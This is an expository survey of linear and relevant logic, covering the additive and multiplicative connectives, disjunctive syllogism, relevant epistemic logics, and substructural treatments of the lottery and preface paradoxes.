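Classical logic treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so the two disjunctions give two conditionals. The multiplicative conditional, A ⊸ B, is ¬A ⅋ B. We can derive its right-hand rule from the rules for negation and ⅋. Given Γ, A ⊢ B, we move A across the turnstile to get Γ ⊢ ¬A, B, then join the two conclusions with ⅋. The additive conditional, A ⇝ B, is ¬A ⊕ B.

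Modus ponens holds for ⊸, since the proof of A, A ⊸ B ⊢ B uses only the left-hand rule and two axioms. For ⇝, the corresponding proof would have to end like this:

```
A, ¬A ⊢ B        A, B ⊢ B
--------------------------  (⊕ on the left)
      A, ¬A ⊕ B ⊢ B
```

Neither of the upper sequents is derivable in MALL when A and B are unrelated simple propositions. In the left one, an arbitrary conclusion follows from a contradiction, which requires weakening on the right. The right one has an unused premise, A, which requires weakening on the left. So A, A ⇝ B ⊢ B is not derivable in MALL.

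An everyday case shows why the failure is reasonable. Suppose Clara believes that it will not rain tomorrow. The right-hand rule for ⊕ lets her conclude "it will not rain, or the match is off", which is the additive version of "if it rains, the match is off". If it then rains, she should not conclude that the match is off, because she has lost her only ground for the conditional, the belief that it would not rain.

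¬A and B each entail A ⇝ B, even when A and B are unrelated. Philosophers call these entailments the paradoxes of material implication. Classical logic accepts both the paradoxes and modus ponens for its single conditional. Of linear logic's two conditionals, only the additive ⇝ has the paradoxes and only the multiplicative ⊸ has modus ponens.

Porello, following David Pym, gives a different reason for doubting that ⇝ is a proper conditional: (A & B) ⇝ C is not equivalent to A ⇝ (B ⇝ C). These formulas are in fact equivalent in MALL. The first is ¬(A & B) ⊕ C, the second is ¬A ⊕ (¬B ⊕ C), and both amount to ¬A ⊕ ¬B ⊕ C. The corresponding relation between entailments does fail, since A & B ⊢ C can hold when A ⊢ B ⇝ C does not. For the multiplicative pair, A ⊗ B ⊢ C holds exactly when A ⊢ B ⊸ C does, which lets us record an inference as a conditional and use it later.

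For the additive pair, the relation fails in both directions. A & B ⊢ B is derivable, but A ⊢ B ⇝ B is not, because B ⇝ B is ¬B ⊕ B, the unprovable version of excluded middle, and an unrelated A does not help prove it. In the other direction, ¬B ⊢ B ⇝ C is derivable, but ¬B & B ⊢ C is not. So an additive conditional need not correspond to any inference from its antecedent to its consequent.

### The four constants

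Classical logic has a constant for "true" and one for "false". Each is neutral for one connective, in the sense that "A and true" and "A or false" are both equivalent to A. Since linear logic has two kinds of "and" and two kinds of "or", it has four neutral constants:

| Constant | Neutral for | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊗ | ⊢ 1 is an axiom; from Γ ⊢ Δ infer Γ, 1 ⊢ Δ |
| ⊥ | ⅋ | ⊥ ⊢ is an axiom; from Γ ⊢ Δ infer Γ ⊢ ⊥, Δ |
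| ⊤ | & | Γ ⊢ ⊤, Δ is an axiom for any Γ and Δ |
| 0 | ⊕ | Γ, 0 ⊢ Δ is an axiom for any Γ and Δ |

Curien derives the rules for 1 and ⊤ by imagining each connective with any number of parts and setting that number to zero. A ⊗ with three parts needs three proofs and combines their premises, so a ⊗ with no parts needs no proofs and has no premises, which gives ⊢ 1. An & with three parts needs three proofs from the same premises, so an & with no parts needs no proofs, whatever the premises are, and Γ ⊢ ⊤, Δ always holds.

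Of the two versions of "false", 0 entails every conclusion, but ⊥ does not. The constant ⊤ can absorb unused premises. Although p, q ⊢ p is not derivable, p, q ⊢ p ⊗ ⊤ is, because q can be used to prove ⊤. We can read p ⊗ ⊤ as "p, among other things".

Porello defines the additive fragment, ALL, without constants so that every derivable sequent contains exactly two propositions. With the additive constants, proofs could start from 0 ⊢, which has one proposition, or p, q ⊢ ⊤, which has three. Porello also excludes the constants from the agendas on which groups vote, since tautologies and contradictions are not open questions.

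### "And", "or", "any" and "every" in English

Some philosophers hold that English already contains the distinction. Paoli traces the claim to Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap and to Stephen Read, and illustrates it with an example from Robert Stalnaker: "Either the butler or the gardener did it." A detective might say this because she is certain that the butler did it, even if the gardener has an alibi. If she then learned that the butler was innocent, she would withdraw her statement rather than accuse the gardener. Or she might say it because only those two were at the scene and she does not know which of them is guilty. She can then infer that if it wasn't the butler, it was the gardener.

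We write the first "or" as ⊕ and the second as ⅋. We may infer A ⊕ B, but not A ⅋ B, from A. We may infer B from A ⅋ B and ¬A, but not from A ⊕ B and ¬A. This invalid inference is again modus ponens for the additive conditional.

Paoli uses the distinction to criticize C. I. Lewis's argument that a contradiction entails everything. From "A and not A", Lewis infers A, then "A or B". Combining this with "not A", he infers B. Paoli objects that the step to "A or B" needs ⊕, and the step from there to B needs ⅋.

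These examples might show only that people can assert one proposition on two different grounds. Paoli replies with the sentence "Someone killed Kennedy". An FBI officer who sees that the president has been shot, but does not know who shot him, can infer that if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did. A bystander who saw Oswald shoot, but barely saw the president's car, would instead suppose that if Oswald didn't kill him, the shot had missed. Paoli concludes that the officer and the bystander believe different propositions, since the same proposition cannot both entail the officer's conditional and fail to entail it.

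He also considers a rival explanation, on which the officer knows *that* someone killed Kennedy and the bystander knows *who* did. He rejects it because knowing who did it implies knowing that someone did, so the bystander would be entitled to the conditional too.

The argument is not conclusive. On learning that Oswald was innocent, the bystander gives up the belief that someone killed Kennedy, but people often give up a premise when they dislike what it would now entail, and that does not show that the premise never entailed it. Someone who thinks "someone" has a single meaning can say that the officer and the bystander have the same belief but would revise it differently because they have different evidence.

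Paoli extends the distinction to "any" and "every". To be justified in saying that any member of a group has some property, we need evidence that an arbitrary member has it, and the same evidence may serve for them all. To be justified in saying that every member has it, in the multiplicative sense, we need independent evidence for each. He finds a precedent in Bertrand Russell, who distinguished "every", "any", "a" and "some" in *The Principles of Mathematics*. But Paoli offers no formal rules for the multiplicative quantifiers. Terrés Villalonga, in *A substructural solution to the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, reports rules by Elia Zardini, who distinguishes "each" from "every". Zardini's rule for "every" needs a separate proof for each object and adds together the premises of all the proofs, as the rule for ⊗ does.

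Paoli's most ambitious application concerns a puzzle that Vann McGee published in 1985 as a counterexample to modus ponens. Polls before the 1980 American election showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. Yet they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, since Carter was the more likely alternative.

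Paoli attributes the apparent failure of modus ponens to an ambiguity in the word "a". People believed that *a* Republican would win because they expected Reagan to, so "a" here corresponds to ⊕. In the conditional premise, "a Republican" has to mean "Reagan or Anderson" in the sense of ⅋, or the rest of the sentence would not follow. The argument therefore uses two different propositions, so it is not an instance of modus ponens.

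Terrés Villalonga accepts the distinction but places it in pragmatics, in what a context adds to the literal meaning of the words. On this view "and" always means the classical "and". The sentence "If one pays 5 euros, one gets a pack of Camels and a pack of Marlboros" can mean that the customer gets both packs, which corresponds to ⊗, or that she gets whichever she likes, which corresponds to &. The choice arises because we know that the customer spends the 5 euros.

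"If" works the same way. If someone has 280 billion euros, they can buy the biggest palace ever built, and if someone has 280 billion euros, they can appear on the *Forbes* list of rich people. Buying the palace uses up the money and appearing on the list does not. Both sentences use the same "if", and the difference comes from what we know about palaces and lists. *Substructural Logics and Pragmatic Enrichment* (Terrés Villalonga 2019) extends this view to relevant logic and to logics in which the order of premises matters. Classical logic gives the literal meanings, and each weaker logic describes a way context enriches them.

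The pragmatic view explains more simply why the distinction disappears when nothing gets used up, and it does not require ordinary words to have several meanings. But the cigarette example is awkward evidence, because a shop offering a choice would normally say "Camels *or* Marlboros". Terrés Villalonga acknowledges that English sometimes expresses & with "or".

Linguists call this use of "or" free choice. From "You may eat an apple or a pear" we infer that we may eat an apple and that we may eat a pear, but not that we may eat both. Barker (2010), in *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning*, argues that linear logic handles this better than classical logic because permission is a limited resource. If A stands for eating an apple and O for "all is in order", then permission to eat an apple is A ⊸ O, which means that eating one leaves everything in order. With P for eating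 a pear, permission to eat an apple or a pear is (A ⊕ P) ⊸ O. This is equivalent to (A ⊸ O) & (P ⊸ O), a choice between two permissions. It does not entail (A ⊗ P) ⊸ O, permission to eat both, because whichever permission we used, the other fruit would be left over. With weakening, we could ignore that fruit, and permission for both would follow.

Aloni (2022), in *Logic and conversation*, offers a rival account that uses a modal logic to model more than literal meaning. She argues that the standard pragmatic explanation, which treats meaning and the rules of conversation as separate, gets free choice wrong. Her criticism does not apply directly to Terrés Villalonga, who holds that context changes what a speaker says and does not merely add a further message. But free choice is weak evidence for linear logic, because Aloni's modal logic may explain the same inferences.

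Grammarians also use the additive connectives to classify words. *Logical Computational Linguistics* (2026) assigns "rice" a category built with &, because the word can be either a name, as in "rice grows", or a common noun. The complement of "is" has a category built with ⊕, because it can be either a name or an adjective, as in "Tully is Cicero" and "Tully is humanist". These connectives describe the roles a word can play in a sentence, so their success in grammar does not show whether the English word "and" has two meanings.

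## Relevant logic and the two ways of combining premises

Relevant logicians arrived at the second "and" through their work on "if". They objected to certain conditionals that classical logic proves, and looked for a logic that would prove the acceptable ones but not the others.

### The rejected inferences

In classical logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true. This leads to the two paradoxes of material implication discussed earlier, that anything implies a truth, p → (q → p), and that a falsehood implies anything, ¬p → (p → q). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* lists a third, (p → q) ∨ (q → r), which holds even when p, q and r are unrelated, because the first half is true if q is true and the second half is true if q is false.

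The American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a stricter conditional, in which "if p then q" holds only if it is impossible for p to be true and q false. It avoids these three results but has paradoxes of its own. A contradiction strictly implies everything, because it cannot be true, and everything strictly implies a logical truth, because that cannot be false. So "the moon is made of green cheese" strictly implies that either it is raining in Ecuador or it is not.

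In the moon example, the premise and conclusion have nothing to do with each other. Relevant logicians object to this, and their formal requirement, called variable sharing, is that a logic may prove A → B only if A and B share at least one propositional variable (a letter such as p or q).

J. Michael Dunn's four-valued semantics gives a short proof that R, the standard relevant logic, meets the requirement for formulas built only with ¬, & and ⊕. A proposition may be true, false, both or neither. We can think of these values as describing the information someone has. Alice, who hears rain while the radio forecasts sun, has information both that it is raining and that it is not, and has none about the canal in Groningen. ¬A is true if A is false, and false if A is true. A & B is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false, while A ⊕ B is true if at least one part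 is true, and false if both are false. A entails B if B is true in every case where A is true, including cases where A is also false.

Suppose A and B share no variables and contain no conditionals. We can give every variable in A the value "both" and every variable in B the value "neither". Any formula built from propositions with the value "both" also has that value, and likewise for "neither". So A is true and B is not, which means A does not entail B. Formulas that contain conditionals need a longer argument.

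A relevant logic must satisfy variable sharing, but variable sharing alone does not identify the bad inferences. The formula p → (q → p) passes the test because p appears on both sides, but R rejects it. R lets us swap the order of two conditions, and swapping p and q here would give q → (p → p), which fails the test. R does accept the step from A to A ⊕ B, even though B may be unrelated to A.

### The system R

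R is MALL, the multiplicative and additive parts of linear logic together, with two additions. Porello, who needs R for his results on majority votes, states them as axioms:

- Contraction: (A ⊸ (A ⊸ B)) ⊸ (A ⊸ B)
- Distribution: A & (B ⊕ C) ⊸ (A & B) ⊕ (A & C)

The first axiom lets us replace a conditional that uses A twice with one that uses it once. Adding a third axiom, A ⊸ (B ⊸ A), would bring back weakening and turn R into classical logic.

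Distribution looks harmless. If Ada is a member and pays either by card or in cash, then either she is a member who pays by card or she is a member who pays in cash. But the sequent calculus for MALL cannot prove it, even with contraction. Write D for A & (B ⊕ C). The closest we can get is this:

```
A, B ⊢ (A ⊗ B) ⊕ (A ⊗ C)
A, C ⊢ (A ⊗ B) ⊕ (A ⊗ C)
A, B ⊕ C ⊢ (A ⊗ B) ⊕ (A ⊗ C)     (⊕ on the left)
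D, D ⊢ (A ⊗ B) ⊕ (A ⊗ C)         (& on the left, twice)
D ⊢ (A ⊗ B) ⊕ (A ⊗ C)            (contraction)
```

The conclusion has ⊗ where we wanted &. To get & we would need A, B ⊢ A & B, and hence A, B ⊢ A, which requires weakening. According to Porello, adding a rule for distribution does not in general repair this, because such a rule also introduces weakening and contraction.

The difficulty comes from the comma, which always means ⊗. In the early 1970s, Grigori Mints and Dunn independently found a sequent calculus for the part of R without negation that has two ways of joining premises. Here the comma stands for ⊗ and the semicolon for the other way, which corresponds to &. (Many authors use the two marks the other way round.) The semicolon allows weakening and the comma does not, so the derivation of A & B that fails for the comma works for the semicolon and gives A ; B ⊢ A & B. We can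 then derive (A & B) ⊕ (A & C) from A ; B, and likewise from A ; C, and combine the two results into A ; B ⊕ C ⊢ (A & B) ⊕ (A & C). Replacing the semicolon with & gives distribution. Nuel Belnap's display logic (1982) is a more general method that also handles many other logics. Porello avoids the problem by using axioms instead of sequent rules.

### Adjunction and fusion

The semicolon and the comma correspond to two ways a person can combine a pair of beliefs. Suppose Dora believes that the first train is cancelled, and that if it is cancelled, the second stops at Ely. She can accept the conjunction of the two beliefs, a step called adjunction, which uses the extensional "and", &. Or she can apply the conditional belief to the other and conclude that the second train stops at Ely. Relevant logicians call this way of combining premises fusion and express it with a different "and", ⊗.

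Fusion can give Dora information that neither belief contains. In an example from Edwin Mares's work, described in the Stanford encyclopedia, our own situation contains the laws of general relativity, and we imagine another in which we see a star moving in an ellipse. Together they let us infer that a very heavy body is acting on the star, though neither contains that information.

This idea lies behind the standard semantics for relevant logic, which Richard Routley and Robert Meyer developed. Its models consist of situations, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and a relation R*abc* among three of them. On one common reading, R*abc* means that *c* contains all the information that results from applying the information in *a* to the information in *b*. A ⊸ B holds in *a* if and only if B holds in *c* whenever R*abc* and A holds in *b*. So q ⊸ q can fail in a situation *a*, because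 applying *a* to a situation that contains q may lead to one that does not. For this reason, p ⊸ (q ⊸ q) is not valid. But q ⊸ q is still a law of logic, because a model also has special "logical" situations, and applying one of these never loses information.

Read (1988), in *Relevant Logic*, argued that fusion belongs in the definition of a valid argument. On the usual definition, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Many people also accept that a conditional follows from some premises exactly when its consequent follows from those premises together with its antecedent. Each principle is plausible, but combined they give the classical conditional. Since ¬A and A cannot both be true, B follows from them by the first principle, so A → B follows from ¬A alone by the second. Read keeps both principles but takes "together" to mean fusion. An argument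 is then valid if the fusion of its premises with the denial of its conclusion cannot be true. The argument from P & ¬P to an unrelated Q fails this test, because Read holds that the fusion of P & ¬P with ¬Q can be true.

Logicians represent a relevant reasoner's total view as a theory, a set of propositions that meets two conditions. If the set contains A and B, it contains A & B, and if it contains A and the logic proves A ⊸ B, it contains B. The first condition, closure under adjunction, is a separate requirement because p, q ⊢ p & q is not derivable in R.

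Ann has a belief about her parcel (p) and one about the neighbours' piano (q). If she is committed only to what some part of her beliefs entails, she is committed to p ⊗ q but not to p & q. A theory that contains p and q also contains p & q, and in R it also contains p ⊗ q, by contraction. Similarly, a theory in R that contains A and A ⊸ B also contains B, because it contains their conjunction and (A & (A ⊸ B)) ⊸ B is provable in R. Some weaker relevant logics lack this law, so their theories can contain a conditional and its antecedent without the consequent.

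A theory can contain both p and ¬p, and so p & ¬p, without containing an unrelated q. The four-valued semantics confirms this, since p can be both true and false while q is neither.

### Disjunctive syllogism

Ed knows that his key is in his coat or on the hook. It is not in his coat, so he looks on the hook. This is disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. It is valid for the intensional "or", where it is modus ponens for ⊸, but not for the extensional "or".

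The four-valued semantics gives a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism for the extensional "or". Let C ("the key is in the coat") be both true and false, and let H ("the key is on the hook") be simply false. Then ¬C is true, and C ⊕ H is true because C is, but H is not true. So ¬C & (C ⊕ H) does not entail H. The fusion ¬C ⊗ (C ⊕ H) does not entail H either. In R the & version entails the ⊗ version, so if the ⊗ version entailed H, the & version would too. Disjunctive syllogism cannot simply be added to R, because Lewis's argument would then lead from any contradiction to any conclusion.

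Øgaard and Standefer, in *Failures of γ*, call the rejection of disjunctive syllogism one of the more radical elements of relevant logic. The obvious objection is that people need it to reason by elimination, as they do when they look for a key, diagnose a fault or rule out a suspect.

One reply is that people who reason this way nearly always mean the intensional "or". Ed believes his disjunction because he always leaves the key in one of those two places, and that habit supports the conditional that if the key isn't in the coat, it is on the hook. The reply covers most everyday cases, but it assumes Ed knows why he believes the disjunction. People often remember a conclusion and forget the grounds for it. If Ed remembers only "coat or hook", he cannot tell which "or" he is entitled to, yet it still seems reasonable for him to check the hook.

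A more technical reply concerns the laws of logic. Wilhelm Ackermann's early system included disjunctive syllogism as a rule, γ. Dropping γ gives E, Anderson and Belnap's logic of entailment, as Méndez, Robles and Salto (2011) recount in *Adding the Disjunctive Syllogism to Relevant Logics*. Meyer and Dunn later proved that dropping γ loses no theorems, since whenever A and ¬A ⊕ B are theorems of E, so is B. Logicians call such a rule *admissible*, and they have since proved that γ is admissible in many other relevant logics. Øgaard and Standefer show that it is not admissible in a wide variety of others, and suggest treating its admissibility as a test of whether a relevant logic is coherent. Meyer and Dunn's result is reassuring to someone who uses E to prove theorems, but it does not help Ed, whose premises are ordinary beliefs and, unlike the theorems of E, may contradict each other.

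Ed can also get part of the way with the extensional "or", thanks to distribution:

```
¬C & (C ⊕ H) ⊢ (¬C & C) ⊕ (¬C & H)     (distribution)
(¬C & C) ⊕ (¬C & H) ⊢ (¬C & C) ⊕ H
```

So he may conclude that either the key is on the hook or his information about the coat is contradictory. If he has no sign of a contradiction, he will naturally ignore the second possibility. Logic alone does not justify ignoring it. Although ¬(¬C & C) is a theorem of R, using it to rule out ¬C & C would be another disjunctive syllogism. Ed has to presume that his information about the coat is consistent, and he would drop this presumption if he felt something key-shaped in the lining. Relevant logicians can therefore allow reasoning by elimination with the extensional "or", but as a defeasible inference, like the one about Tweety.

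### Relevant reasoners in a classical world

The key is either in the coat or not, whatever Ed's information is like. Several recent systems of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, build on this contrast by using classical logic for the facts and relevant logic for the agent's beliefs. They write □A for "the agent believes that A". Hector Levesque had combined the two logics in this way, but his system had no adequate conditional. *Relevant Reasoners in a Classical World* (Sedlár and Vigiani 2022) supplied one.

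The models contain Routley–Meyer situations, some of which count as possible worlds. A possible world is complete and consistent, and the model's conditions make "not" and "if" behave classically there. A formula is valid if it holds at every possible world. The agent believes A at a world if A holds in every situation that fits her beliefs there, and those situations need not be possible worlds. At the actual world it is either raining or not, but the situations that fit Alice's beliefs contain both "it is raining" and "it is not raining".

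Sedlár and Vigiani's central result is that if the chosen relevant logic proves (A₁ & … & Aₙ) → B, then anyone who believes each of A₁ to Aₙ also believes B. A classical proof is not enough, so Alice can believe a contradiction without believing everything, and can believe B without believing that A implies B. The rule requires at least one premise, so she need not believe every law of logic. They also give axioms that prove exactly the valid formulas for a wide family of relevant logics.

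They describe their agents as automatically *aggregating* beliefs, by adjunction, but not automatically *combining* them, by modus ponens. The claim about combining is true of the weakest logic in the family, BM. But if the agent reasons in R, the rule itself makes her beliefs closed under modus ponens, because R proves (A & (A → B)) → B.

These agents are still idealized. A speaker at AAP (2026), the conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, objected that agents in such systems know every relevant consequence of what they know. Beth, the student who has learned some axioms but has not proved a theorem that follows from them, would believe the theorem if its proof were relevant.

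Sedlár and Vigiani (2024), in *Epistemic Logics for Relevant Reasoners*, had already removed this idealization. They represent an agent's state of mind as a collection of separate propositions instead of a single body of information. They give up adjunction, citing evidence from the philosophy of mind that people store information in separate structures and reason in distinct "frames of mind". They also give up closure under entailment, because someone may have a justification for A but none for some consequence of A. They keep only closure under relevant equivalence, so if the relevant logic proves that A and B imply each other, anyone who believes one believes the other.

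An agent may believe ¬p ⊕ q without believing p → q, even though the two are classically equivalent and so true at exactly the same possible worlds. The proof uses a situation that contains p and ¬p but not q. It contains ¬p ⊕ q because it contains ¬p. But if applying the situation to itself yields nothing beyond what it contains, it does not contain p → q, because applying p → q to p would yield q. The same kind of situation is a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism.

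An anonymous reviewer pointed out a tension here, since relevant logic itself has the rule "from A and B, infer A & B". Sedlár and Vigiani answer that this rule only joins theorems, so it doesn't apply to an agent's ordinary beliefs. They add that fusion may represent "and" between beliefs better than & does.

The 2024 system is more realistic about limited thinkers, but it places very few requirements on their beliefs. In its basic form, someone may believe that Ada is a member and pays by card without believing that she is a member. In *(Relevant) Epistemic Logic & Knowledge as Belief Based on Correct Evidence*, Sedlár (2025) proposes an intermediate system, in which an agent believes whatever is entailed by any single piece of evidence she recognizes. She therefore believes the parts of any conjunction she believes, but need not conjoin beliefs that rest on different evidence.

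| Someone who believes… | must also believe… | Classical epistemic logic | Sedlár and Vigiani 2022 | Sedlár and Vigiani 2024 | Sedlár 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything at all | every law of logic | yes | no | no | no |
| A & B | A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A, and also B | A & B | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | A → B | yes | no | no | no |
| A, and also ¬A | an unrelated B | yes | no | no | no |

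The table shows the basic version of each system, and all three of the newer ones allow for further axioms.

Relevant logic still permits some clutter. If an agent's beliefs are closed under relevant entailment and she believes A, she also believes A ⊕ B for every B. Vigiani's *Relevant Epistemic Logic with State-Sensitive Topics* closes attitudes only under relevant consequences that stay on topic. Ferenz's *First-Order Relevant Reasoners in Classical Worlds* (2024) extends the 2022 logics with the quantifiers "all" and "some".

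Sedlár's 2025 system also defines knowledge. An agent knows A if some correct evidence that she recognizes entails A. For example, Daniel sees a woman in the library and wrongly takes her for Camille's sister. Camille's sister is also in the library, but out of his sight. Daniel's belief that Camille's sister is in the library is true, but he does not know it, because his evidence includes a mistake about who the woman is. Sedlár leaves open what makes evidence correct, so different theories of knowledge can use the definition.

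*Relevant Epistemic Logic and Knowledge as Belief Based on Correct Evidence* sets out an earlier framework in terms of single situations. In that framework, evidence for "A or B" always includes evidence for A or evidence for B. This is awkward, because Ed could not have evidence that the key is in one of two places without evidence for one in particular. The 2025 system avoids the problem by treating a piece of evidence as a proposition, which many different situations may support. For both versions, Sedlár proves a representation theorem, which shows that a few simple algebraic laws for belief and knowledge capture everything the models require. When he presented the 2025 logics, he had not yet added knowledge shared by a group, and it was still open whether the logics are decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure could settle which formulas are valid.

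Evidence can also conflict with other evidence, as Alice's does. Sedlár (2026), in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, studies *coherent* justification, in which the evidence for a claim is consistent with every other consistent piece of evidence the agent could have. Classical logic can define this using negation, and Sedlár shows that intuitionistic logic can too. Relevant negation cannot define it, because a situation may contain both A and ¬A, so ¬A does not rule A out. Sedlár adds a separate operator for evidence that A does not hold, and proves that the resulting system is sound and complete.

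## Believing each and believing all: the lottery and preface paradoxes

Sedlár and Vigiani's 2024 system lets someone believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". Probability gives a reason to allow this even for a thinker with perfect memory and unlimited time.

### The two paradoxes

Fay is watching a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. She believes a proposition whenever its probability, given what she knows, is at least 0.95. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so she believes of each one that it will lose. If she may join her beliefs with "and", she must also believe that all 100 tickets will lose. The probability of that is 0, since she knows that one will win.

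The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented this lottery paradox in 1959, with a million tickets. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recounts coming upon a related puzzle as a graduate student in 1964. A mathematics textbook author had admitted in the preface that errors must remain, while presumably believing each statement in the book.

Suppose Gwen, a historian, writes a book making 400 claims. Each has a probability of 0.99, and whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The probability that all 400 are true is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018. By Fay's standard, Gwen should believe each claim and also believe that at least one of them is false.

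Both paradoxes rest on three principles:

- **Threshold.** It is rational to believe a proposition if and only if its probability reaches some fixed level short of certainty. Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke.
- **Closure under conjunction.** Anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may rationally believe "A and B".
- **Consistency.** It is never rational to believe a proposition and also believe its negation.

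Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* (2024) uses the lottery against the "if" in the first principle, since Fay could escape the paradox by denying that 0.99 is enough for belief. It uses the preface against the "only if", since Gwen could insist on believing the whole book however improbable it is. But that would not be enough, because the "if" would still commit her to believing that the book contains an error.

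### How uncertainty adds up

The conjunction "A and B" is false only if A is false or B is false, so its improbability is at most the sum of theirs:

1 − P(A and B) ≤ (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B))

Rearranging gives P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1. With more premises, each one adds at most its own improbability to that of their conjunction. A conjunction is also never more probable than its least probable part.

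The lottery reaches the lower limit exactly. Two tickets cannot both win, so the ways in which Fay's beliefs could be false never overlap and their probabilities simply add up. Independent claims like Gwen's do slightly better:

| Number of beliefs, each with probability 0.99 | All true, lottery | All true, independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
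| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.95, Fay can believe that five particular tickets will all lose, but not six.

The two cases also differ in how one belief affects the next. If Fay learns that 80 tickets have lost, 20 are left, and each has a 0.95 probability of losing. After one more loses, that probability falls to 18/19, below her threshold. If Gwen learns that 80 of her claims are true, each of the rest still has a probability of 0.99.

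### The substructural solution

Paoli applied the distinction between "any" and "every" to the lottery. In his view, Fay may believe that *any* ticket will lose, meaning that whichever one we pick will lose, but she may not believe that *every* ticket will lose. Her belief that some ticket will win amounts to a long conditional: if ticket 1 loses, then if ticket 2 loses, and so on, then ticket 100 wins. Paoli concludes that this belief, which does not rest on a belief about a particular ticket, does not contradict her belief that any ticket will lose.

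Terrés Villalonga works the idea out in linear logic. Let Γ be Fay's grounds, that the lottery is fair and has 100 tickets and one winner, and let L1 be "ticket 1 loses", L2 "ticket 2 loses" and so on. The grounds support each of these claims, which we write as Γ ⊢ L1, Γ ⊢ L2 and so on. These are not logical entailments, since ticket 1 may win, so we have to add them to the logic as axioms. For two tickets, the argument then goes as follows:

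```
Γ ⊢ L1      Γ ⊢ L2
--------------------   (& on the right)
    Γ ⊢ L1 & L2

Γ ⊢ L1      Γ ⊢ L2
--------------------   (⊗ on the right)
  Γ, Γ ⊢ L1 ⊗ L2
--------------------   (contraction)
    Γ ⊢ L1 ⊗ L2
```

Fay can derive the additive conjunction L1 & L2 & … & L100, which means that any given ticket will lose, from a single copy of her grounds Γ, so she may accept it. Deriving the multiplicative conjunction L1 ⊗ L2 ⊗ … ⊗ L100, which means that every ticket will lose, takes 100 copies of Γ, and only contraction could reduce these to one. Without contraction, Fay may reject the ⊗ conjunction, as she should, while accepting the & conjunction.

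The solution therefore depends on giving up contraction. Giving up only weakening would not help, because relevant logic keeps contraction, so the & conjunction entails the ⊗ conjunction and the paradox returns. Affine logic, which keeps weakening but drops contraction, blocks the paradox as linear logic does. Elia Zardini, whose earlier solution Terrés Villalonga builds on, worked in a logic of this kind.

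Terrés Villalonga argues that Fay should not use her grounds twice because drawing a conclusion can change the grounds for it, an effect she calls a reaction. If Fay supposes that ticket 1 loses, only 99 tickets could still win, so ticket 2 is slightly less likely to lose.

She describes a fake lottery to show that this is not true of every lottery. Its million tickets all have odd numbers, but someone has replaced each number in the drum with the next one up, so every number drawn is even. Even if we learn this one ticket at a time, supposing that one ticket loses does not weaken our grounds for thinking that another will. We should then accept that every ticket will lose.

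She therefore revises the principle of conjunction. If drawing our conclusions does not change the grounds for them, we may conjoin them in the ordinary way. If it does, we may conjoin them with &, but with ⊗ only if the changed grounds still support them all.

The preface paradox is harder, because Gwen's claims do not affect one another. Terrés Villalonga's solution is to add "not every claim in the book is true" to Gwen's list of beliefs. Suppose readers confirm 102 of the 400 claims. The probability of an error among the other 298 is then just under 0.95, so Gwen should give up the belief she stated in the preface. If instead she is certain that the book contains an error, each confirmed claim makes her more suspicious of the rest. In either case, confirming some claims affects other beliefs on the list, which did not happen with the claims alone.

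Terrés Villalonga holds that the words keep their classical meaning, so on her view Fay's statement that each ticket will lose is literally false. Fay can still reasonably assert it because people in this context understand it in the additive sense.

### Dropping the rule, limiting it or raising the threshold

Kyburg's solution was to give up closure under conjunction, and he joked that people who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". On his view, Fay can still believe that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, because the probability of this, 0.98, is high enough, not because she believes each part. He rejected the proposal that we should believe only what is certain, since it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

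Refusing to conjoin is not enough, because Lissia and Sprenger (2024) prove in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* that the paradox returns if we replace closure under conjunction with modus ponens. In classical logic, Gwen's belief that the book contains an error is equivalent to a nested conditional: if claim 1 is true, then if claim 2 is true, and so on through claim 399, then claim 400 is false. She believes claim 1, so by modus ponens she can remove the first condition. After 399 such steps she concludes that claim 400 is false, although she also believes that it is true. Kyburg therefore has to restrict modus ponens as well, and Lissia and Sprenger ask which useful inferences would then remain.

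They propose allowing someone to conjoin two beliefs unless she already believes that the conjunction is false. If Fay believes of each ticket that it will lose, and never believes anything less probable than its negation, their rules commit her to every claim about the tickets that is more probable than not. She must believe, for example, that tickets 1 to 49 will all lose, a claim with a probability of 0.51.

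Makinson keeps conjunction but treats it as a "lossy" rule, comparing it to compressing a digital image, which loses some detail each time. By the bound given earlier, the conclusion's improbability is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities, so we can use the rule a few times if we start from premises well above our threshold.

He contrasts this with adding a premise to an uncertain argument, which can remove all support for the conclusion in a single step. Fay gives ticket 1 a 0.99 probability of losing, but learning that it has won reduces that probability to 0. Joining two conclusions that each have a probability above 0.5 can never produce a conclusion with probability 0.

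Makinson also gives up the principle that rational beliefs must be consistent. He suggests tolerating a known inconsistency if it takes a large number of beliefs to produce it and removing it would require a lot of effort. The probability bound makes the first condition exact. If a collection of propositions cannot all be true, their improbabilities must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.95, each of Fay's beliefs has an improbability of at most 0.05, so it takes at least 20 of them to produce a contradiction. As for the second condition, Gwen could keep rechecking her sources, but eventually her time would be better spent on something else.

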